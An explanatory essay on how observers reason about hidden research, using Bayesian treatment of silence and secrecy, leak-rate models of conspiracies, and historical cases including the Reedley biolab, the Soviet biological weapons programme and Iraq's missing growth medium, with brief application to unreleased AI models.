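# Assuming the worst about research nobody can see: how the inference works and how often it is right

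## The argument and its parts

Someone makes a worst-case assumption about hidden research when they conclude, or at least act as if, an actor is doing the most harmful thing it could plausibly be doing out of sight. Research counts as hidden here if outside observers cannot see it, whether or not anyone is deliberately concealing it. Governments have long reasoned this way about each other's weapons programmes. People now reason the same way about private biology laboratories and about the companies and governments that build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

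Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The actor could do X.
2. The actor would gain from doing X.
3. Nobody outside is placed to see whether the actor does X.

Therefore the actor is doing X.

The premises can all be true and the conclusion still false. A sixteen-year-old whose parents are away for the weekend could hold a party, would enjoy one, and has nobody in the house to report it, but only some sixteen-year-olds in that position hold one. To reach the conclusion, an observer needs some idea of how many do, which the premises don't provide.

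A similar argument followed the discovery of a laboratory in Reedley, California, a farming town of 26,000 people. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The building contained laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice, which a worker later said were engineered to catch and carry the COVID-19 virus. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* (2023), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes vials labelled with names such as HIV, others labelled in a code that officials never fully broke, and a freezer labelled "Ebola". The operator, Jiabei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen living under a false name. According to local officials, the FBI closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed the building held no weapons of mass destruction,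 though members of Congress were less sure.

In May 2026, after a two-week trial, Zhu was convicted of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The court put off sentencing again in October, so the case is still open, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). What the vials held will probably stay unknown because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) declined to test them.

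### Ability, motive and sight

Ability is usually the easiest premise to support, and analysts tend to overstate it. Herbert Lin writes in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012) that a threat assessment should combine the harm an adversary could cause, the adversary's ability to cause it, and the likelihood that it will. Analysts who look at ability alone leave out skill, so they overlook the mistakes real adversaries make. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, even though a faulty random number generator was slowing it down. Only someone who read the code could have known about the fault. At Reedley, the ability premise was weak for Ebola, the greatest fear. Work with Ebola requires a laboratory of the highest safety level, which the warehouse plainly was not, and the Committee could not explain how Zhu would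 have obtained the virus.

Motive depends on the actor. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University argues that a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state. The state cannot aim it, and to protect its own people it would have to design a vaccine and give it to everyone beforehand, which would be hard to hide. Pannu worries more about terrorist groups and lone actors, who may not make that calculation. The argument covers only pandemic viruses, and states can have uses for other biological weapons. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the Soviet Union ran an offensive biological weapons programme.

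The Reedley investigators had the opposite problem, because they could see no motive for the collection. Zhu's business was buying counterfeit tests and relabelling them as American, which required no pathogens. There was little or no market for tests for most of the pathogens named on the vials, and keeping them cost money. The Committee found this alarming, and it was a good reason to investigate, but failing to find an innocent motive does not show that Zhu had a guilty one.

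The premise that nobody is looking answers the objection that no one has seen any sign of X, because it explains why there would be no sign even if X were happening. Unlike the other premises, it gives no reason to think X is happening. Lin notes that without hard information, an analyst has little basis for arguing against a worst-case reading of an adversary's intent, so assessments can be expected to move towards the worst case. Lin also allows that the worst-case reading may be correct.

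### Possible, probable, or worth acting on

Two people can accept the same premises and come away with different conclusions, each of them expressed as "we have to assume X".

One conclusion is that X is possible. The ability to do X is enough to support this, as long as nothing rules X out. Adam Schiff, then a member of the House, claimed only this much when he said the Reedley operators "might be experimenting with things that could be of profound health risk".

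Another claim is that X is probable, which requires comparing X with the other explanations of the same facts. Lin gives the example of an attack on American computers that investigators trace to machines in an imaginary country, Zendia. The government may have ordered the attack, or junior officials may have launched it without permission. It could also have come from citizens with a grievance, a criminal gang acting at the government's request, or outsiders who had taken over the Zendian machines. The trace fits all five explanations, so a government order is possible, but an investigator needs some reason to prefer it to the other four before calling it probable.

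Another conclusion is that we should act as if X were so. This is a planning assumption, a proposition that people act on as a precaution without believing it. A technician who puts on gloves to handle an unlabelled vial has formed no opinion about what is in it. Wearing gloves is a minor inconvenience compared with an infection, so the precaution is reasonable even without a high probability that the vial is infectious.

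The Committee moved between these conclusions in a single passage. It wrote that it was "entirely within the realm of probability" that vials labelled as one parasite held something far more dangerous. Its reasons, that labels can be wrong and that known fraudsters ran the laboratory, showed only that this was possible. It had no evidence of how often the labels were wrong. It did not need that evidence to argue that the CDC should have tested the vials, since testing was feasible and local officials had offered to pay. Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the Committee's criticism.

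### Unregulated, unmonitored, secret

Research can be out of view for reasons that tell an observer very different amounts about the people doing it.

Research is unregulated when no rule applies to it. The United States has mostly controlled risky pathogen research through conditions on federal grants. The Committee, drawing on government auditors, noted that privately funded experiments to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen fell outside federal oversight unless the pathogen was a "select agent", one of a listed group whose holders must register. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The *United States Government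 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) again works through prohibitions on federal funding. It also has institutions monitor certain research paid for from other sources, as the law firm Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* points out, but a company that takes no federal money has no grant to lose. The AI equivalent is a company training a model in a country whose law sets no conditions on training. An observer learns almost nothing from such gaps in regulation, because every harmless laboratory and company is in the same legal position.

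Research is unmonitored when nobody checks it, whether or not a rule applies. Rules applied at Reedley, but the warehouse had no licence for laboratory work, and its operators threw out dead mice without using the licensed haulier required for medical waste. Nobody was checking until Harper saw the hose. The Committee concluded that no one knows whether other such laboratories exist, because there is "no monitoring system in place". Pannu calls private laboratories "our blind spot" because, apart from registration for select agents, the government has no legal mechanism for going in to find out what pathogen work they do. An AI company may likewise publish rules for how its staff use an unreleased model but give outsiders no way to check that staff follow them.

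Secret research is research that someone conceals. The standard example in biology is the Soviet biological weapons programme. An example in AI would be a government that trained a model at a classified site and denied that the site existed. Concealment takes effort, so unlike a gap in the law, it is some evidence that the actor has something to hide, but it is poor evidence of what that is. Zhu's false name looks sinister alongside his freezer marked "Ebola", but he had reason to use one whatever the freezer held, because he was a fugitive from Canada, wanted after a theft of American intellectual property that had led to a $330 million judgment.

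### The worst that is plausible

A worst-case assumption about hidden research is supposed to be the worst possibility that fits what observers know about the actor's means, skill and aims, rather than the worst they can imagine. Deciding what fits takes judgement.

In its emergency planning, the British government writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each national risk. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the "worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the officials responsible for a risk, its "risk owners", specify the scenario, which must be "challenging yet plausible". Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then review it.

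The scenario also has a separate likelihood estimate, given in bands from below 0.2% to above 25%, which covers two years for malicious acts and five for everything else. The scenario for a future pandemic has half the population falling ill, with a likelihood of 5–25%. Planners therefore see the bad case and its probability side by side, which makes the two hard to confuse. The Cabinet Office described the scenarios in an earlier edition as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". The drawback of leaving out the extremes is that it excludes the rarest disasters.

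Hidden research seldom gets this treatment. The person who decides what is plausible is often already worried, and no panel reviews the result. Lin describes two pressures on intelligence analysts. Many feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be. Policymakers also tend to find an assessment useless if it admits to great uncertainty, which gives analysts a reason to play the uncertainty down. Readers can then mistake the worst case for an estimate of what is likely.

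Analysts also combine worst-case assumptions. Lin observes that they often credit an adversary with every weapon it could have, each working at its best and used without error, and compare this with a defender who performs as usual. The adversary then always wins on paper, even when the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose that an adversary's weapons, numbers, skill and luck each have a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as the analyst fears. If the four are independent, the chance that all are that bad is one in 10,000. In practice they are not independent, because a rich adversary tends to have good weapons and good people, so the true figure is higher. It still cannot be more than one in ten, and a report that describes the four together as "the threat" does not show how unlikely the combination is.

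The Committee did test whether a biological weapons programme at Reedley was plausible. It found that the pathogens named on the labels, apart from Ebola, were inconsistent with one, since most were of kinds that can harm individuals but are unlikely to cause mass casualties. This finding depends on the labels being accurate, and the Committee did not trust them.

### Two settings

Biological research is hard to judge from outside mainly because of dual use, meaning that the same equipment, materials and skills serve both medicine and weapons. The Reedley warehouse held a safety cabinet, a centrifuge and ultra-cold freezers, as many medical research laboratories do. The company's representative told the city that the mice were valuable for studying immunology and cancer, and mice of that kind can be valuable for such research.

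International law has the same difficulty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, came into force on 26 March 1975 and now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. The ban depends on purpose because it covers biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful uses, such as preventing disease, cannot justify. A culture that is lawful in a vaccine plant may therefore be unlawful in a facility with no peaceful use for it. Under Article X, members also promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful ends.

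The Convention lacks verification, meaning checks by another party, such as inspections, of whether a member is doing what it says. Negotiations on a compliance system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, as Dando and Whitby (2025) recount, and the subject was still under discussion in August 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). A member that suspects another can consult it, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Only Russia has used Article VI, in 2022, over claims about Ukrainian laboratories that doc.surf's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes as debunked. No member filed an Article VI complaint against the Soviet Union or Iraq, although both violated the Convention.

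Companies hold AI models that they have not released, some still in testing and some already in use inside the company, and governments may run closed projects of their own. Training a large model takes chips, buildings and electricity, which all leave traces an observer can look for, but the finished model is a file. Lin's remarks about software weapons apply here too. Copies are free, so counting them is uninformative, and someone has to examine the program itself to learn what it can do. An analyst who has never seen the inside of a tank can still rule out a speed of 100 miles an hour over rough ground. Experience with other software sets no such limit, so worst-case assumptions about an unreleased model can be more extreme.

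### Four terms

A few terms from probability help explain where such an argument goes wrong, and the example of the parents who went away for the weekend can illustrate them.

The prior is the probability that an observer gives to an activity before considering the evidence. If one in ten sixteen-year-olds left alone for a weekend holds a party, parents who know nothing else should start at one in ten. The detection probability is the chance that an observer would have noticed the activity if it were happening. A neighbour who stayed in on both nights might notice nine parties out of ten, while a neighbour who was on holiday would notice none. Both can truthfully tell the parents that they heard nothing, but only the first neighbour's report is evidence that there was no party. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a prior in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which each report should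 change the parents' estimate.

The parents make a false positive if they decide there was a party when there wasn't, and a false negative if they decide there wasn't one when there was. Trying to avoid one error tends to produce more of the other, unless the parents find a better source of information.

The CDC said it had "no evidence" of select agents at Reedley. According to the Committee, the agency had done little more than read the English labels on some of the vials. That method cannot detect a select agent in an unlabelled vial.

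## What silence shows when nobody is looking

Bayes' rule puts a figure on how much a clean result, such as the CDC's at Reedley, is worth.

Imagine 100 laboratories, of which 20 are doing something forbidden, so that the prior, p, is 20%. Say an outsider would notice half of the guilty laboratories, which makes the detection probability, d, 50%. Ten guilty laboratories then come to light and ten stay quiet, along with the 80 innocent ones. The chance that a quiet laboratory is guilty is therefore 10 in 90, or 11%. In general, the guilty and unnoticed make up p(1 − d) of the whole and the innocent make up 1 − p, which gives:

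probability of hidden activity after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories are guilty. If an outsider would notice 90% of the guilty ones, only two remain among the 82 quiet laboratories, or 2.4%. If the outsider would notice none of them, all 100 laboratories are quiet and the share that is guilty is still 20%.

| Prior | After silence, d = 0 | After silence, d = 50% | After silence, d = 90% |
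|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The column for d = 0 describes a place that nobody is watching. If one person starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the worst is happening there and another thinks 80%, ten years of silence will change neither estimate, so anyone who concludes that the worst is happening is relying on their prior.

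Silence is evidence that an activity is absent whenever d, the chance of noticing the activity if it exists, is above zero. An observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and silence is at least slightly more probable when there is no activity to notice. The effect can be tiny. With d at 1%, silence lowers a 20% probability that the activity exists to 19.8%, so for practical purposes the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right.

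Estimating d is most of the difficulty. Two neighbours who would each notice half of all parties would together notice three-quarters of them, but only if they listen independently. If one repeats what the other says, the second report adds nothing. The formula also assumes that observers never raise false alarms. If a neighbour sometimes complains when there was no party, their silence is weaker evidence than the formula implies, and it is no evidence at all if they complain every other weekend whether or not there was a party.

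Observers may also have looked in only some of the places that matter. In May 2002 John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open. That October a group arranged by the Center for Defense Information visited nine Cuban biotechnology sites in three days. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Cuba had reported eleven relevant institutes, and the group saw five of them. If a weapons programme was equally likely to be at any of the eleven, and a visit was certain to expose it, d was five in eleven. Finding nothing would then lower a 20% suspicion to 12%. The visitors had said from the start that this was not a thorough inspection, so the real d was lower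 and the suspicion should have fallen by less.

### When secrecy itself is evidence

Someone who accepts all this may still point to the secrecy. Why would they hide it if it were harmless?

How strongly secrecy suggests guilt depends on how many innocent laboratories are also secretive. In the earlier example of 100 laboratories, suppose all 20 guilty ones are secretive, and so are 40 of the 80 innocent ones. Guilty laboratories are then twice as likely to be secretive as innocent ones. Of the 60 secretive laboratories, 20 are guilty, so learning that a laboratory is secretive raises the probability that it is guilty from 20% to 33%. If all 80 innocent laboratories are secretive too, the probability stays at 20%.

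The updated odds of guilt are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the rate of secrecy among guilty laboratories divided by the rate among innocent ones. If the ratio is two, a prior of 20%, or odds of one to four, becomes odds of one to two. The ratio is limited because the guilty rate cannot exceed 100%. Moving from 20% to above 50% therefore requires a field in which fewer than a quarter of innocent laboratories are secretive, and reaching 90% requires one in which at most one in 36 are. Commercial research is unlikely to meet either condition, because companies guard their methods from competitors, and military research is even less likely to.

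Secrecy also reduces what an observer can see, which is easy to mistake for evidence of guilt. Suppose outsiders would notice 90% of forbidden work at an open laboratory and have noticed none. The probability that the laboratory is guilty is then 2.4%. If it had always been closed, with d at zero, the probability would be 20%, or 33% if secrecy were also twice as common among guilty laboratories as among innocent ones. Only the increase from 20% to 33% comes from treating secrecy as suspicious. The increase from 2.4% to 20% comes from losing the reassurance that outsiders could have noticed forbidden work and didn't.

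Intelligence agencies' lists of warning signs for biological weapons include secrecy. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes a 1993 list from the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service that includes secret research programmes. The list also includes high-containment laboratories, recruitment of skilled specialists and fermenters of more than 50 litres, all of which a country with a vaccine industry is likely to have. A list that the American Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center compiled the same year is more useful, because it compares about forty features of a weapons facility with the corresponding features of a legitimate one. An analyst needs both sets of features to judge whether a given feature is evidence for either kind of facility.

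Even then, prior beliefs can influence the judgment unnoticed. In 1970 the same writer had examined whether outsiders could tell offensive from defensive biological research, and concluded that perhaps they could, but that their verdict depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the country's programme as a whole. He or she later conceded that this was circular.

### How long people keep a secret

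So far we have treated d as a single number, but the longer a project runs, the more time its staff have to expose it. People who say "someone would have talked" are claiming that d is high. Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how high in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*.

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, q, of exposing it in any year, through whistleblowing or a blunder. Among N people, the chance that at least one does so in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − q)^N. Grimes treated exposures as random events arriving at the rate φ, so that the chance that the secret is out after t years is:

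L = 1 − e^(−φt)

L does the same job as d in the silence formula.

To estimate q, Grimes used three American secrets that came out. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years, when the agency had 30,000 staff. In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service, whose staff Grimes put at 6,700, withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for 25 years. The third secret was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which lasted six years among about 500 staff. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives a q of about 4 in a million for PRISM and for Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI.

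With the lowest of these values, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure under 5% can have at most about 2,500 members if the secret must last five years, 1,257 for ten years and 251 for fifty. Grimes concluded that large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed.

Three days after Grimes's paper was published, a reader found a mistake in it, described in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016). For secrets whose keepers gradually die off, Grimes had used a formula that works only when the yearly risk is constant. The calculated chance that the secret had come out rose for some decades and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. The *Correction* that Grimes published in March 2016 adds up the changing risk over time, replacing φt with the integral of φ. It also revises one headline figure. Grimes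 had written that the risk for a one-off event passes 5% with about 650 participants of average age 40, and the corrected text puts this at 1,328 participants within ten years. The results for groups of constant size did not change, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected form.

The choice of q matters far more. In the discussion that followed nmrqip's post, another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could get a general value from three cases when one was more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. His answer is a fair defence of the claim about huge conspiracies, but it doesn't help with a project of ordinary size. If 1,000 people have worked in silence for ten years and the prior is 20%, the chance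 of exposure by now was 4% using the PRISM value and 89% using the FBI value. Silence therefore lowers the 20% to 19% in the first case and to 3% in the second. An observer who doesn't know which of the two the project resembles learns very little from the model.

Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed one, so L takes at least three years to reach 95%, however many people know. Grimes's estimates for the moon landing (411,000 people, 3.7 years) and a suppressed cancer cure (714,000 people, 3.2 years) are close to this minimum, and they reflect the form of the equation more than anything about NASA or drug companies.

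Hagen's more basic objection, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), is that Grimes sampled only secrets that failed. This is like estimating how long marriages last by interviewing only divorced people. Nobody can list the secrets that have held, so we don't know how biased the sample is.

Hagen also objects to the headcounts. Grimes counted everyone NASA employed at its peak as a party to the supposed hoax, whereas Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal one. By Grimes's own figures, 251 people would have a 95% chance of keeping a secret for fifty years. Grimes has a partial answer, because he also counted whole institutions when estimating q. If only 1% of NSA staff knew about PRISM, the true q is about 100 times higher than his estimate, and this cancels the overcount for a theory in which 1% of staff would also know. The errors cancel only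 if the two shares are similar, and a project that tells few of its staff what they are working on will stay secret for longer than he estimates.

Hagen's third point is that a leak may change nothing. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden. Few people took much notice until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before succeeding in 1972. So d in the silence formula has to be the chance of a leak that observers would believe.

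### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran a very large biological weapons programme in secret. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), it began in 1928, and the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, as diplomats were finishing the Biological Weapons Convention. The whole programme became illegal when the Convention came into force in 1975. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make weapons in wartime, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the number of people involved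 at 65,000.

Grimes's formula uses q, the chance that any one person who knows a secret exposes it in a given year. With his lowest q and a constant 65,000 people, the formula gives the Soviet biological weapons program an even chance of being exposed within three years. It gives a 97% chance of exposure between March 1975 and October 1989, when the first senior insider defected. If only a tenth of the staff knew what they were working on, the 97% drops to 32%. The estimate of q comes from American institutions, whose employees could call a newspaper, while Soviet scientists faced greater risks if they talked.

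Western governments had little evidence about the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the 2012 book's description of American intelligence on the subject as "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s. So d was low, and an analyst in 1978 who took the lack of reports as a sign that the Soviet Union was honouring the treaty would have been wrong, while one who took it as a sign of cheating would have been right about the programme, but for a bad reason.

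In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first report outside the Soviet Union to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and signs of a visit by the defence minister. The United States had held this material for months, but nobody had checked it for signs of an accident until there was a rumour of one.

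A CIA report of 15 October 1979 already mentions a suspect biological warfare installation in Sverdlovsk, and American agencies wrote the following March that they had long suspected the site. They lacked evidence of what went on inside. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* states that Western analysts had "completely missed any clue" that the Soviet Union was making material for biological weapons, which is too strong, at least about suspicion.

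The March 1980 judgement in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* is based partly on the Soviet government's official silence, "in sharp contrast to usual public announcements" of natural epidemics. This is a sound use of secrecy as evidence because the committee compared the silence with what the same government did when it had nothing to hide. But the comparison supports only the conclusion that the outbreak was not ordinary. Soviet officials might have been just as quiet about an accident with a vaccine, or with the defensive research that the Convention allows.

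The committee rejected those explanations mainly because it thought the number of victims implied more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required. It concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them.

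Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. The explanation was reasonable, since anthrax was endemic among livestock in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. In 1988, two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them gastrointestinal and 17 of the skin. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine its evidence, called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew of anthrax. Meselson had reason to be wary of the intelligence agencies, because their accusation that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia had turned out to be unsubstantiated.

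Another of Meselson's reasons was weaker. An American professor who spoke Russian had been living in Sverdlovsk that April and had seen nothing unusual. But a visiting academic might well have missed fewer than 100 deaths in a city of more than a million, when most of the victims lived or worked in one district. If the chance of noticing them was one in ten, the professor's account should barely have changed anyone's view.

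After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to investigate on site. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from a compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). They had home and work addresses for 66 patients and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. Sixty of those locations fell in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it that week.

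Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther out along the same line. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along this line on Monday 2 April, before the first person fell ill, and very rarely during the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site.

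This vindicated the American agencies on the main point, though not on the details. Early reports had put the deaths at a thousand or more. Analysts also thought the outbreak lasted so long because some victims inhaled anthrax and others later ate infected meat, but people can fall ill weeks after inhaling it, as researchers had found in the 1950s.

The map also did not show what Compound 19 was for. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which was compatible with defensive research, but American weapons specialists thought the amount must have been pounds.

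Two defectors settled the question of the programme's purpose. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in late October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy director of Biopreparat now known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and confirmed that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

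Between the two defections, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership about the programme as many as fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Leitenberg reports that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew about it. His denials were weak evidence either way, because an innocent leader would have said the same. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russian officials later denied it again.

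The most alarmed observers were therefore right that the programme existed, and even they underestimated its size. But they could also be too pessimistic about details. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had fitted biological warheads to intercontinental missiles, and the delivery systems it did have could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Someone who assumed the worst about everything would have prepared for an attack on American cities that the Soviet Union could not carry out, when the likelier targets were in Europe and China.

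Three Russian defence ministry laboratories stayed closed, and in 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether they still did offensive work. This case also belongs in the first column of the table. The Soviet programme's record justifies a much higher prior probability of offensive work for these laboratories than for most, but two more decades of silence had added no information. Leitenberg and Zilinskas acknowledged this in their book, where they raised the possibility of a continuing programme and then wrote that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".

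### What Soviet officials believed about the United States

Soviet officials made the same inference about the United States, and they were wrong. President Nixon's government announced the end of the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed the stockpiles over the next few years, but many on the Soviet side believed that the programme had continued in secret.

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to pass on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year.

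The work the United States did openly was also ambiguous. Nixon's directive confined the country to defensive research, but with the proviso that this "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. A Soviet analyst who learned of such work could not easily have told it from a weapons programme, and American analysts had the same problem with Compound 19.

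The belief that the United States had an offensive programme should have weakened over time. From 1971 until 1992, Soviet intelligence never worked out where such a programme might be. An official who began 80% sure that it existed, and who gave Soviet spies only a one-in-ten chance of finding it in any year, should have been 33% sure after twenty years of failure. To stay at 80%, the official would have had to believe that the search had no chance of succeeding.

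Historians differ on how much the false belief mattered, and Leitenberg has described its influence differently over time. The 2012 book suggested that the American deception may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In the Federation of American Scientists' more cautious summary of the book, the deception may have reinforced Soviet officials' existing belief, which gave their programme "impetus, if not legitimacy". Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These positions are compatible if the belief led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax in a programme it would have had anyway.

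Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee papers obtained in 2006 never mention the American deception. This omission is weak evidence, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision to expand dates from 1971. Officials writing fifteen years later had little reason to mention an old intelligence report, even an influential one. Leitenberg's interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists are better evidence, though they rely on memory and candour. The chronology is harder to dispute. No other country had a programme when the Soviet Union started its own in 1928.

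## Counting missing materials in Iraq and in the AI chip supply

Observers who cannot see inside a building can sometimes use a material balance to find out what went into it. An inspector adds up what an actor made or imported, then subtracts the use that records or measurements confirm and known losses such as spoilage. The remainder, or gap, might have gone into something hidden.

Suppose a bakery's owner suspects an employee of baking bread at night to sell privately. The bakery bought 2,500 kilograms of flour last year. It threw away 40 kilograms that got damp and used 2,400 kilograms to bake 4,000 loaves, with 600 grams of flour in each. That leaves 60 kilograms unaccounted for, so if the figures are right, the employee baked at most 100 secret loaves. The owner still doesn't know whether the employee baked any. If the bakers' scoop holds 615 grams instead of 600, a difference of 2.5%,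 the daytime loaves used 2,460 kilograms and no flour is missing.

Errors can also hide a loss. If the scoop holds 585 grams, 120 kilograms are missing, although the books show a gap of only 60. The employee might also have brought in flour that the owner never knew about. The gap is an upper limit on hidden activity only if the supply figure is complete and nobody has overstated the use or the losses. Treating that limit as an estimate assumes the worst, because it assigns every missing kilogram to the hidden use.

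### Growth medium in 1995

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied ever having had biological weapons. It admitted only to a research programme of ten people who had written ten papers.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance for growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, so buying some is normal. Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, according to UNSCOM's April 1995 report. Inspectors had found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left some 17 tonnes unaccounted for.

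Iraq said its health ministry had ordered too much by mistake. Officials said they had sent the missing medium to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed it after the war along with the paperwork. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the 1988 imports would have lasted about 195 years, while the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. Poor record-keeping could not plausibly explain the missing 17 tonnes, because the hospitals would have used only 1.4 tonnes in seven years even if they had drawn on no other supply.

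Other details counted against the story. Medium spoils after opening, so hospital laboratories normally buy it in packs of a kilogram or less. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and did not include the types that hospitals used most. Within months the health ministry was buying small packs of two types, though Iraq supposedly had more than two tonnes of them to spare. Iraq said the drums had gone only to regions that later had riots, and none to Baghdad. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

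Most of this evidence would have been just as damaging if inspectors had found all 39 tonnes. No hospital needed the medium in that form, so even the medium in storage was as hard to explain as what was missing. The gap also meant that Iraq might have already used some.

UNSCOM also had evidence unrelated to the growth medium. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. Iraq described Al Hakam as an animal-feed factory, but its design included expensive safety features that a feed factory doesn't need, and Iraq had falsified the import papers for some of the equipment. UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these things for a weapons programme and used some of them to make biological agents. After other governments supplied more documents, UNSCOM repeated this conclusion on 20 June in the United Nations' *Ninth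 report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995).

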